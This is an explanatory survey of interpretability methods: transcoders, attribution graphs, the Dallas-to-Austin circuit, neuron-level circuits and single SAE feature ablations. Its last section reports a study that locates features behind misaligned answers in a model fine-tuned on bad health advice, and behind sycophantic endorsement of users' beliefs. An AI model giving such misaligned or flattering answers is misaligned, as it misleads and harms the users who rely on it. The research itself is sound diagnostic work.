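A transcoder is an auxiliary network that stands in for a feed-forward block's computation by predicting the block's output from its input, using a few active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains in the graph, since one feature can replace a series of near-copies in successive layers, but it can also hide steps in the original model's computation.

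Replacing all the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model at the AI company Anthropic, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as constants. They also hold the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run, as some LRP rules for transformers do. The replacement model then produces exactly the original model's output. These steps guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

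### Building and pruning the graph

With these parts frozen, an earlier feature s affects the input of a later feature t linearly. The strength of the link is

edge(s → t) = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s. The weight w_st adds up all the paths from s to t that don't pass through another feature. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the feature's threshold decides whether it becomes active.

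In the small network, the edges are the contributions from the basic LRP step, such as the 2 and −1 that the spoke detector receives from x1 and x2. LRP uses these contributions to divide the final score, but here each edge measures a contribution to the next feature's input.

Ameisen and colleagues call the result an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the likely outputs. An error node feeds into later features but has no inputs of its own, so a trace cannot go back past it. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024, for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to its source.

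A graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence along routes of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For the small network, the influence on the wheel score is 0.33 for x1, 0.42 for x2 and 0.25 for x3. x2 has the most influence because it feeds both detectors, even though its relevance under the 0-rule is −1, compared with 4 for x1. High influence is therefore a good reason to keep a node in a diagram of routes, but it doesn't measure how much the node raised the score.

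The default pruning setting keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output. This reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. The researchers label the features by reading example texts, then group similar ones by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

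In the graph, one route runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to features that promote the word "Austin". A second route runs from the word "capital" through features that promote the names of capitals in general, and joins the first at "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that skips the Texas features.

They tested these routes by changing the feature groups in the original model:

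- Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group that promotes capitals and left the Texas group largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the Texas group and activating California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

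An intervention on the Texas group alone would have shown that "Austin" depends on it, but not what activated it. The graph suggested that Dallas did. The researchers also used the graph to choose which of the millions of features to change and which others to watch. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it could not establish that the original model uses the same route. The change to "Sacramento" is direct evidence that the original model can get from a state to its capital through these features.

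### How much the interventions confirm

Some interventions test little because their effects are almost guaranteed. Suppose feature A feeds B, B feeds C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A will almost inevitably weaken B, because the researchers keep the attention weights fixed and the link from A to B is linear. The effects on C and on the word could fail to appear, so Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

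As a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effects on later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs identify features that affect each other, but it doesn't test whether they correctly predict an increase or a decrease, because the comparison used absolute values.

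The researchers also made the same changes to the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects diverged over the following layers, more in size than in direction. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones.

The published tests are coarser than these. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often setting them to the negative of their original values, and chose the layer range with the strongest effect. Such tests can confirm that a group pushes the output in a certain direction, but not that the edges have the right size.

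A plausible explanation of one suppression result can also fail to predict another. When the model was adding 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 made it answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same explanation, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues report these correlations but don't report what fraction of the links were confirmed. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of their published cases come from those prompts.

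### Causes that the graph omits

Like LRP with frozen attention, an attribution graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word. For one multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found other features that seem to mark correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the graph had not connected them to the model's choice.

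An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it can be divided among pairs of features, one at the word that attends and one at the word that receives attention. With 100 active features at each word, a single score has 10,000 pairs, and a model has many attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues left dividing scores this way to future work.

AttnLRP uses its softmax rule to send relevance to queries and keys. A more recent method, ACC++ (Franco and colleagues, 2026), instead breaks down the matrices that compute the attention scores. It traces the flow of information from one forward pass, without patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACC++ revealed several families of circuits across individual name-completion prompts. A single circuit for the whole task would hide these differences.

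Attribution graphs also omit inactive features by default. With inputs of (5, 6, 1), the small network's spoke detector is off, so the graph would contain only the outline detector. Setting x2 to zero would turn the spoke detector on and raise the wheel score from 7 to 11, but in the graph x2 would appear to support the score. To find suppressed features in a language model, the researchers compared pairs of similar prompts and examined the features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

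### Circuits made of neurons

Part of the case for learned features is the large number of neurons a circuit seems to need. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons wrongly counted the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output instead of its neurons. The block computes its neurons with a nonlinear function, and a matrix then mixes them to form that output.

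On the verb-agreement task in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. When Arora and colleagues scored the neurons with RelP, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect results, making the circuits about as compact as those of SAE features. Neurons also reproduce the block exactly, so these circuits need no error terms or auxiliary network.

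They then traced the question about Dallas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of the 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

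Arora and colleagues found similar steps in a different model with different units, which makes it less likely that the two-step route is an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder. Their result is weaker evidence about the exact groups, because they knew which groups to look for. Some of the group names are also imprecise. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the group for saying "Austin" includes one that responds to words ending in "un".

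### Other prompts and other tasks

A circuit that affects the output may not describe how the model performs a task in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five language models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. They examined whether the same units recur across examples of a task, and whether removing those units hurts performance on that task more than on others.

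A task's circuit consisted of the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples. In each table cell, the first number comes from an integrated-gradients method and the second from RelP.

| Units | Typical share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7 points, 5.4 points |
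| Neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4 points, 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components were consistent between examples but hardly specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Neuron circuits were specific to a task but inconsistent between examples. In preliminary tests on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE features were also specific to a task, but only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits.

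The low consistency may be partly due to the size of the circuits. The top 10% of neurons is more than 22,000 units, about a hundred times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement. Many of those units probably have little effect, and small changes in the prompt could easily change which ones are included. But neurons recurred much less than large components at every circuit size that Li and Subramani tried, down to 1%. The graph for Dallas could therefore be accurate for that prompt but tell us little about how the model answers other questions about capitals.

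The scoring method also affects which components a circuit includes. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. An analyst comparing two circuits should therefore compute both with the same method.

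A difference between circuits is weak evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears, "A B C" appears again later, and the model must predict "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each also worked on tokens of other frequencies. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

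Repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits. The search seems to pick one of several sets of connections that can each perform the task. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect the different mechanisms. Their circuits consist of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so the tests could still have missed differences between individual features.

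The test has to be strict enough to reveal this. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, even connections that the search rejected. Keeping them raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Whether single features are necessary

Circuit tests usually remove many features together. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed one feature at a time. They chose features that respond to a single word because the expected effect is then clear. Removing such a feature should lower the model's score for that word.

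Across seven combinations of language model and SAE, the average score fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers tested, but most individual effects were small. Removing a feature changed the score by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features but only 13% of ordinary-noun features, by far the largest group.

The result also depended on the SAE. With the LlamaScope SAEs, the word's rank recovered to within a factor of two of its original value in 96% to 98% of cases, so other parts of the model could largely make up for the missing feature. Features from two other families of SAEs were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues found such differences between families even on the same language model, and think SAE training methods may be responsible. A feature's importance in a graph therefore reflects the choice of SAE as well as the language model.

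### Features behind an unwanted answer

An analyst who only needs to know which features to change doesn't have to trace the links between them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) took this approach at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* ("latent" is another word for an SAE feature). They studied a model that was trained on inaccurate health advice and then misbehaved on other subjects too.

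They collected pairs of answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one acceptable. For each answer, they estimated how much the loss would rise if the activation along a feature's direction took its average value:

attribution = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

The loss is the negative log-probability of the answer, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation a, d is the feature's direction, and ā is the average activation. Suppose the activation along d is 3 above average, and the slope of the loss along d is −0.2 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the acceptable one. The attributions are then −(−0.2 × 3) = 0.6 and −(0.1 × 3) = −0.3. The difference of 0.9 suggests the feature favoured the misaligned answer.

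Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over the prompt tokens and over 35 pairs of answers, and kept the 100 features with the largest averages. Averaging reduces the influence of any one wording. The formula uses the whole activation along d rather than the SAE's value for the feature, so other features with similar directions can add to the result.

They then changed each feature's activation, generated new answers, and had another language model grade them. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the features chosen by attribution affected the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This is stronger evidence for the attributions than the words associated with the features, although many of those words, such as "fraudulent" and "immoral", fit the behaviour well.

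Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 148 pairs of answers to repeat the procedure with a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both experiments. It is most active on heated political writing, and they named it "provocative". Strengthening it in a separate, aligned model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%.

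Those increases show that the feature can produce both kinds of behaviour. Suppressing features in the misbehaving model itself is more informative about what produced the original answers. Many of the top 100 features reduced the unwanted behaviour when suppressed.
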